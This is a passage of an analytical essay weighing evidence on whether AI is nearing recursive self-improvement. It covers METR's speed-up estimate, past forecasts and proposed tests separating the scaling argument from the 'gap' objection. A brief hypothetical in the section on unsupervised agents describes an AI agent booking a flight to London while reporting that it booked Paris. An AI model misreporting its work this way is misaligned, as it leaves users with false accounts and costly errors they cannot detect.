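The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Without that jump, Anthropic's scores imply progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection. She answers, citing the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

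METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic gave earlier in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could explain the results from public models alone, but not those from internal models.

Comparison with other companies makes the acceleration look smaller. Naam thinks much of it came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and METR accepts this as one possible explanation. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to undermine the result and was convinced by it.

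Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different account. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. That is evidence against one-time changes, but weaker evidence against sustained faster growth in spending on staff and data, so the two findings may partly agree. The cause matters for extrapolation because progress that depends on rising spending will slow when spending does, while progress that depends on better AI could continue to reinforce itself.

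### Does the loop speed up or settle down?

Whether faster improvement becomes an explosion depends on step 4, so a company can improve its models twice as fast without starting one. Small differences in how speed responds to progress lead to very different futures. Rodriguez describes two years' worth of progress taking one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. The table compares this with a case in which each block of progress adds half as much speed as the one before.

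| Block of progress (two years each at the old pace) | If speed doubles with each block | If each gain in speed is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months, at 2 times the old speed | 12 months, at 2 times |
| Second | 6 months, at 4 times | 8 months, at 3 times |
| Third | 3 months, at 8 times | 7 months, at 3.5 times |
| Fourth | 6 weeks, at 16 times | 6½ months, at 3.75 times |

In the first case, an infinite amount of progress would fit into two years, which is impossible, so something must eventually slow the loop. That could happen before or after superintelligence. In the second case, AI permanently speeds up research, but always to less than four times the old speed. Both cases begin with the same doubling, so METR's figure for October 2026 is consistent with either.

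METR looked for obstacles in computing power, data and ideas, and found no evidence of any large enough to stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The company says it has crossed a threshold it set for itself, at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the statement appears in its stock-market filing and rests partly on what the company expects from its next models. The claim concerns step 3, and it does not show whether the next doubling of speed will be easier or harder than the first.

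### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", wrote in response to METR's report that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. On November 10 his group, the AI Futures Project, published an update whose authors all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group now puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Mother Jones notes that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

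These forecasts support one another less than they seem to, because several forecasters changed their minds in response to the same report. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, which is the area outsiders can see least. If that estimate is too high, every forecast that depends on it is too early.

Rodriguez says METR's speed-up arrived a few months earlier than "AI 2027" projected. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated by more than 100 times the length of task that agents can complete at work, though it used METR's kind of task and warned of a gap between such tasks and real work. Both comparisons can be right, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant. One of them told METR that people find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing what works. Someone who can check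 the results quickly doesn't need an agent that finishes a month-long project alone. The short length of tasks that agents complete at work is therefore weaker evidence against the feedback argument than Naam suggests.

### What would the loop improve?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. AI research is especially exposed to this because a company can have agents try thousands of changes to its training methods and keep whichever raise a score. This loop will run fastest on abilities that can be measured well. METR accepts that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. The loop could produce a system with superhuman results on everything anyone can measure but only modest gains in research judgement.

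Defenders of extrapolation answer that the scores can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores did not start rising much faster when AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A model that improves at difficult, checkable research may also find better ways to train judgement, such as by predicting which experiments will work and then running them. Many judgements about AI research can eventually be checked this way, though what to test must be chosen first.

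People still have to choose the loop's target. When METR asked models to design tests that measure whether AI is getting better at something, none of the designs was useful. Until that changes, the loop can run no faster than people can choose its target, except where an old score is good enough.

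## Whose predictions have held up?

Many of the people now arguing about superintelligence have made predictions before, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. They are a useful check on both positions if they named an outcome somebody can look up. Many famous predictions named no such outcome or gave no date.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) about progress and risks in several fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. These questions include four AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. On all four benchmarks, the models did better than the forecasters had expected.

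| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
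| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unexpectedly fast progress in language models would raise all four results, so they are not independent. If we treat them as one surprise, the experts gave the actual outcome about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

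The superforecasters were sometimes too optimistic about technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favored the formula. Even so, for periods of two or three years and for things people already measure, this result supports step 3 of the scaling argument, that the rise will continue.

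### Marcus and the wall

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that the measures that had improved with scale, such as predicting the next word, did not capture "genuine comprehension". Sam Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". GPT-4, released a year later, was much better than its predecessor.

In February 2025 Marcus defended the article as a warning about pure scaling, which he thought had by then failed. He could cite two people with no reason to agree with him. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that scaling laws are not physical laws. OpenAI's figures show the plateau Marcus described, but it was temporary, and abilities kept rising throughout it because of reinforcement learning and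 chains of thought. Those methods are also deep learning, so his defence works for what he wrote about scaling laws but not for his title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

In 2025, Marcus also predicted that customers would be disappointed when errors persisted, and that there would be "a major correction, possibly soon". But the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion that year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. He also predicted that many AI companies would never earn back their investments, which revenue figures can't confirm or refute.

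The best test of Marcus's views is a bet he offered in 2022, after Musk said that AGI might arrive before 2029. According to *Gary Marcus*, a wiki page that reproduces Scott Alexander's account, Marcus named five things AI would not do before 2029 and said he would concede if it did three. The five were understanding a film, answering hard questions about a novel, cooking competently in any kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

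The last item is probably the closest to being achieved, since an OpenAI model has already translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. The agents that ported Bun wrote far more than 10,000 lines of code, but they worked from an existing program and introduced errors. The kitchen task looks like Marcus's safest choice, because it needs a robot. Musk had not responded when Alexander wrote about the offer.

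### Pinker and the trophies

In his open letter, Alexander accuses Steven Pinker of making the same mistake three times. He dates the first to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, when Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent.

The second was in 2022. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander argued that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could count the trophies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the same exchange, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

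In 2023 Pinker pointed out that language models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." That prediction is harder to score because he did not say which quantity he meant. Test scores cannot grow exponentially for long because they stop at 100%, but the time horizon has grown exponentially since 2023.

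Alexander, Pinker's opponent, chose these examples, but Pinker concedes the main point. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He kept his view that intelligence is not a single quantity, a view that does not depend on how well GPT-4 counts.

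In November Pinker turned to Alexander's own record, noting that the year "AI 2027" had named as most likely was about six weeks away. That is a fair reply, though the scenario's worst events come in 2030.

Pinker's caution about predicting harm from AI has held up better than his forecasts of its abilities. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers* (2023), he argued that people who fear a new technology forget the countermeasures that others will take, such as learning to distrust machine-written text. A forecaster on the other side seems to have made a similar mistake.

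### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the period up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, American restrictions on chips for China, and AI assistants becoming common in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, but the real number is in the billions.

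His forecast for 2025 is the most relevant to the dispute over scaling. "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore," he wrote. He thought developers would instead let models run longer before answering and organise many copies into "bureaucracies", which we would now call teams of agents. So in 2021 he predicted both the slowdown in pretraining that Marcus later pointed to and the methods that kept progress going. He says he reasoned from what the technology obviously allowed next and was lucky with the exact years.

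Kokotajlo was wrong about several other things. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political worlds. He now says he was basically wrong about this and is unsure why. Pinker's countermeasures are one possible explanation, but nobody has tested it, and effective propaganda might also go unnoticed. Kokotajlo overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them mainly on mathematics, code and web research.

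A reader graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. Five of the seven wrong claims were about 2024, the last year graded. The claims about technology were more accurate than those about society.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of the 2021 scenario, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027", so he had a reason to praise the earlier scenario. There is also a problem of selection. Suppose 200 people had written such stories in 2021, each with only a 1% chance of looking this accurate by luck. The chance that at least one would is

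1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

and we would now be reading that one. Few people wrote anything as detailed, so luck is probably not the whole explanation, but nobody knows how many failed scenarios we have forgotten.

"AI 2027" avoids this problem because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, in spring 2029. The group has since moved its dates earlier again because of evidence that AI is speeding up research.

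### Dates that passed

Musk's forecast is the clearest failure on the enthusiasts' side. In 2024 he predicted AI that would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Two months before the end of 2025, the best agent still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Forecasts that AI would replace workers have also been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff, but it went back to hiring people the next year. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.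 His forecast was hedged, but it looks about a year early for programming and much too early for most other jobs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer with the prediction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do*, an early 2026 discussion of his forecasts, put the best figure at $60 billion and called this his clearest miss. One reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, was not bad.

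A missed date does not show whether a prediction will come true later or never. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Musk's about superhuman AI would have missed their dates if progress were merely slow, and also if current methods lacked something essential. These misses are therefore good evidence against trusting such dates, but weak evidence for the gap objection.

### Forecasts collected in advance

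The fairest records are of forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcomes. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and posts, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
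| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for test scores were good, apart from one large underestimate. For effects outside the laboratory, these enthusiasts predicted half the actual revenue and three times the actual public worry. Epoch AI also found that people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

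Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Sceptics like him can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they may think the scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Both sides can therefore predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about superintelligence.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a method that more forecasters could copy. It chose five kinds of task in advance and, for each, named an easy task that it gave AI about an 80% chance of completing during 2026 and a hard one that it gave about a 20% chance. If those estimates are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the five easy tasks and one of the five hard ones. One of the easy tasks was to play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and in May Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps.

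### What researchers thought in 2025

Surveys record experts' opinions, which have been wrong in both directions. The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America. The survey found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

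The survey question covered all current approaches to AI, so the doubt is broader than the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* suggests. But the question was only about scaling up those approaches, so a respondent who expected AGI soon from a new idea could also have answered "unlikely". Respondents chose to take part, and people at the companies that build the largest models were probably a small minority. All the respondents answered before most of the results that have since made scepticism harder to maintain, including the 2026 proofs.

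Among the roughly 55% of respondents who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, or rule-based. It is hard to say whether a language model that writes programs and checks its proofs in Lean meets that description, so a forecast about the share of symbolic techniques may never be clearly settled.

Ilya Sutskever's change of emphasis carries more weight because he had helped make the case for scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, and he thought they generalised far worse than people. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something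 important would still be missing.

Sutskever had by then left OpenAI to run a smaller company with less computing power, so he had a stake in the idea that research matters more. His prediction that progress would not stall has held up well. OpenAI credits its 2026 improvement in pretraining to both research and computing power, which doesn't fit neatly into either of his two ages. He still expected a system that learns as well as people do within about 5 to 20 years, so he thought researchers could close the gap.

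### How far the record reaches

Sceptics have repeatedly pointed to a task a model could not do and inferred that larger or better-trained models would fail at it too. Later models did well on three such tasks: working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase, ignoring irrelevant details about kiwis in a maths problem, and solving ARC's grid puzzles. This is a good reason to distrust the next argument of that form. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss doubts about research judgement or goal formation, because hardly anyone made forecasts about those with deadlines that have already passed.

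Williams thinks the tournament and Kokotajlo's scenario favour the bold forecasters on capabilities, and that seems right. Their advantage is smaller outside capabilities, where they were too early about jobs and wrong about propaganda. Accuracy in the tournament is also little reason to trust a forecaster's views of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI.

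The record looks more decisive than it is because people remember it selectively. One side repeats the superforecasters' 2.3% and the other repeats Musk's date, but almost nobody repeats that the median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than a point. Opponents also do much of the quoting, as when Marcus quotes Musk and Alexander quotes Pinker. The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

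## What evidence would tell the two positions apart?

People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the benchmark scores of 2025 about equally well, so those scores could not show which group was right. A result separates two views only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose someone starts out undecided, with 50% on the scaling argument and 50% on the gap objection. If the scaling argument gives a result probability s and the gap objection gives it probability g, then after seeing the result this person should believe the scaling argument with probability

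s / (s + g)

| Scaling argument gives the result | Gap objection gives it | Belief in scaling if it happens | Belief in scaling if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A result of the first kind should change belief only slightly if it happens and more if it doesn't, because it is more likely under the scaling argument than under the opposing position. Ten independent results of this kind would raise belief in the scaling argument to 79%, but benchmark records aren't independent of one another, just as the four AI results in the 2022 tournament weren't.

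### Why another benchmark record settles little

Another benchmark record belongs in the first row because sceptics expect it too. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from both sides published in Asterisk in 2025, expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and thought this possible even for ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", added that AI can do well on a benchmark without the job it is named after becoming easy to automate, so a new record would not count against their view.

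Even very hard tests have this problem if every question has a definite answer. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. But the problems required known methods, and John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. What he finds unclear is whether it can run research from beginning to end, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

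Low scores can also mislead. Sous and his colleagues re-examined 250 answers that graders of physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and found physics errors in only 12. The rest had been marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers.

A weakness in today's models is also poor evidence, because it fits both the view that current methods will overcome it and the view that they never will. Better tests measure how fast a weakness shrinks, or look for an ability that one side thinks current methods will never produce.

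### Does judgement improve as fast as checkable work?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes the AI companies' research as a bet that training on millions of checkable tasks will teach general problem-solving, such as how to make progress for weeks on an open-ended project. If the bet is right, models should improve at judgement tasks about as fast as at checkable ones, perhaps after a delay. The gap objection predicts that performance on judgement tasks will fall further and further behind.

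A tester could choose a set of judgement tasks and checkable tasks now and give them to every new generation of models, alongside human professionals. Experts would grade the judgement tasks without knowing whose work they were reading. The tester should compare odds of success rather than percentages, because the gap in percentages can change even when models improve at the same pace on both kinds of task. Suppose models succeed at 10% of the judgement tasks and 50% of the checkable ones, and the odds triple every year on both. The rates are 25% and 75% after one year and 50% and 90% after two, so the gap grows from 40 points to 50 and then shrinks back to 40.

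Graders can spoil the test if developers train models to please them. So can differences in how easily models can practise each task. Agents have improved much more slowly at using computers than at writing code, even though anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website. Patel thinks one reason is that a task must be easy to practise at scale ("grindable") as well as easy to check. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. An ability may therefore lag only because nobody has built a place to practise it, which more money could fix. The tester could account for this by including tasks that are easy to check but hard to practise. If judgement tasks lag no further behind than those do, lack of practice is enough to explain the lag.

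METR found that none of the tests its models designed was useful, but it has measured this only once. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that developers have tried hard to make reinforcement learning carry over beyond checkable tasks, without large gains so far. It describes models as having "sub-intern level judgement" in many areas, even within software engineering. This is an impression, not a measurement, and it gives no rate of improvement. Repeating METR's judgement tasks a year after the first round would be more informative than many new benchmarks.

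### Could a model that knows only old books find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exception among humans, so a system that passed would be a superintelligence.

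If Musk is right, a pass would be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose the chance of success is 20% if the scaling argument is right and 1% if the gap objection is right. A pass would raise an undecided person's confidence in the scaling argument to 95%, while a failure would lower it only to 45%.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect failure. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for inventing new explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he reasons that models learn from the errors in their predictions, and Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and astronomers had explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit by supposing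 there was a hidden planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a system trained to reduce error would also have added a planet. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

But Einstein had a reason to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, whereas Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system good at deduction could notice this contradiction without new data.

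Zahavy's concession also makes 1911 a questionable cutoff date. His main example of a creative leap is Einstein's realisation that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Einstein published the principle based on this idea in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model can make the leap on its own.

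### What models trained on old text can do so far

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 does not work reliably, so researchers have to train new models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens. Neither is well suited to Hassabis's test, partly because Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

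Modern knowledge gets into old text easily, because libraries add catalogue notes to scanned books and editors add introductions and footnotes. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training a model to hold a conversation can also make it more modern. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate Talkie's replies and to chat with it, and an early version wrote in listicles after this training. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited replies in the training data to words from the old passage they were based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

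To check a cutoff, researchers measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events, in bits per byte:

surprise = total prediction loss / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Luo and colleagues compiled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured each model's surprise in bits per byte. A 100-byte sentence with a total loss of 55.5 nats, for example, has a surprise of 0.8 bits per byte. Surprise rose after the cutoff date in models trained on old text, but stayed roughly level throughout in a modern Llama model. This check would reveal widespread leaks of later text into the training data, but it can't rule out one stray page about curved spacetime, which could ruin Hassabis's test.

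The bigger problem is that these models are weak. On an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, against 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either. Both sides would expect such models to miss general relativity. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But much of that text is badly scanned, and in their experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. People may not have written enough by 1911 for the full test to be possible. Developers might compensate with reinforcement learning on mathematics known at the time, which would require no modern facts.

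Levine and colleagues have already run a smaller experiment. They gave Talkie, whose training text predates digital computers, a few example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right, which is generous. Every correct answer was either a single line or a slight change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

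Models trained on old text do slowly but steadily better on this test as they get larger. If the scaling argument is right, still larger models will write longer programs that don't resemble the examples, whereas the gap objection implies that they will never get past small edits. Researchers can check these predictions with each new model, long before anybody can run the test on general relativity.

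### A new concept nobody has found yet

Researchers could avoid the difficulties of old text by using a question that is still open. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that answering an open question is stronger evidence of creativity than rediscovering something known, provided the researchers record the question, the available information, the system's setup and the human contributions before they know the result. It also notes that recombination can be creative, since many discoveries join existing facts in a way nobody had recognised. That counts against any test that a model fails merely because its ideas draw on earlier ones.

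In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, after work with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit, a longtime critic of speculative physics, called the project a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory is right, it will count against Zahavy only if the central idea came from the model, and nobody can establish that without a good record of who contributed what.

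### Can an agent learn a job and keep what it learned?

An employee learns a lot in six months at a company, but an AI agent's network is the same after six months of work, because developers stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. Updating the parameters during use is risky because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex adjusts gradually. The ability to keep learning without this loss is called continual learning. For now, agents mostly rely on notes, which software stores in files and later adds to the model's input.

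Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agreed. Hassabis also lists continual learning among the abilities AGI still needs, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. Amodei thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and Pathways AI still describes agents as struggling to absorb new knowledge from their users. But Douglas's forecast is hard to judge because he did not say what would count as satisfying.

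The companies may not need models that store what they learn on the job in their parameters. Their best argument, as Patel sets it out, is that a model that can read six months of experience at once doesn't need to do this. If the scaling argument is right, agents will therefore improve over months on a job as models learn to handle longer texts and keep better notes, whereas if the gap objection is right, they will stay as inexperienced as new hires.

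To test this, an employer could run one agent in a real job for six months, then give the same new tasks to that agent, to a fresh copy of the same model with access to the same company files, and to a person hired when the agent started. The difference in performance between the experienced agent and the fresh copy would measure what the agent learned. Replacing the model with a newer one halfway through, or having engineers tidy the agent's notes, would spoil the comparison.

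*Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) describes a small-scale version called Continual-ARC. An agent solves grid puzzles that come back later with new inputs, so it helps to store the method rather than the answer. Each wrong answer or extra demonstration uses up part of a budget of 16. When three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose what to write in their notes, the notes saved them almost none of this budget. One agent loaded its notes on nearly all of the 175 returning puzzles, but they contained only general advice.

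In 46 cases, the agent's memory retrieved notes that named the returning puzzle. The agent solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the others. The notes may have hurt its performance, since it used its programming tool much less often when its memory was on. But it may also have written more notes about harder puzzles, which could explain the lower success rate even if the notes did no harm.

When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could save. This one added instruction fixed much of the failure, so the agents could use a memory once they were told what to remember. That is encouraging for the scaling argument. But the researchers decided what was worth remembering, which a good employee does alone.

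### Can agents work for long periods without supervision?

In the joint statement, both groups allowed that AI might still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029, such as "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. A failed booking in 2027 therefore wouldn't favor either position. The "AI 2027" group thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. An early success or a failure in the mid-2030s would therefore help tell the two positions apart.

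Both groups were thinking of rare disasters, not average performance. A human travel agent might book an inconvenient flight 5% of the time, costing the traveller $50. An AI agent might make a mistake only 1% of the time, but a worse one, such as booking a flight to London and reporting that it had booked Paris, at a cost of $1,000. The AI agent succeeds more often, but its mistakes cost an average of $10 per booking, compared with $2.50 for the human's.

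In a fair test, agents would work without help on tasks drawn at random from work that people actually need done. Every attempt would count, and someone would return months later to look for errors that nobody had noticed. Long tasks would make the test expensive, because establishing high reliability takes hundreds of successes. Staff could spoil it by quietly steering easy or well-described work towards the agents. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's success rates for agents working alone on tasks of a few hours, and from the first two CRUX case studies. Neither establishes a success rate for weeks of work without supervision.

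### Can models choose problems worth solving?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who could predict his exam questions. He was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher when he began a PhD, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. Many scientists suspect that language models resemble him. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, the physicist Suvrat Raju thinks they lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth studying.

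In most of the successes so far, people have judged which problems to work on. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger describes bringing OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold the atomic nucleus together. Several physicists had failed to solve it, but they understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Strominger said that at one moment he felt he was working with a creative person. But he had already chosen the problem, and it takes skill to choose one that is both valuable and ready to be solved.

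Models can also choose their own research topics. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude suggest topics in high-energy physics, pick one and write a draft paper together. They finished in hours, and people then spent weeks checking the draft. The experiment doesn't show whether models choose good topics.

A funding agency could compare models with established researchers by collecting proposals from both, removing the names, funding a random selection, and asking experts years later which results mattered. If the scaling argument is right, each generation of models should come closer to the researchers' results. If 10% of the researchers' projects and 5% of the models' projects prove valuable, a comparison of 100 of each could easily miss the difference by chance, and detecting it reliably takes more than 400 of each. The experts may also favour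 questions that resemble their own.

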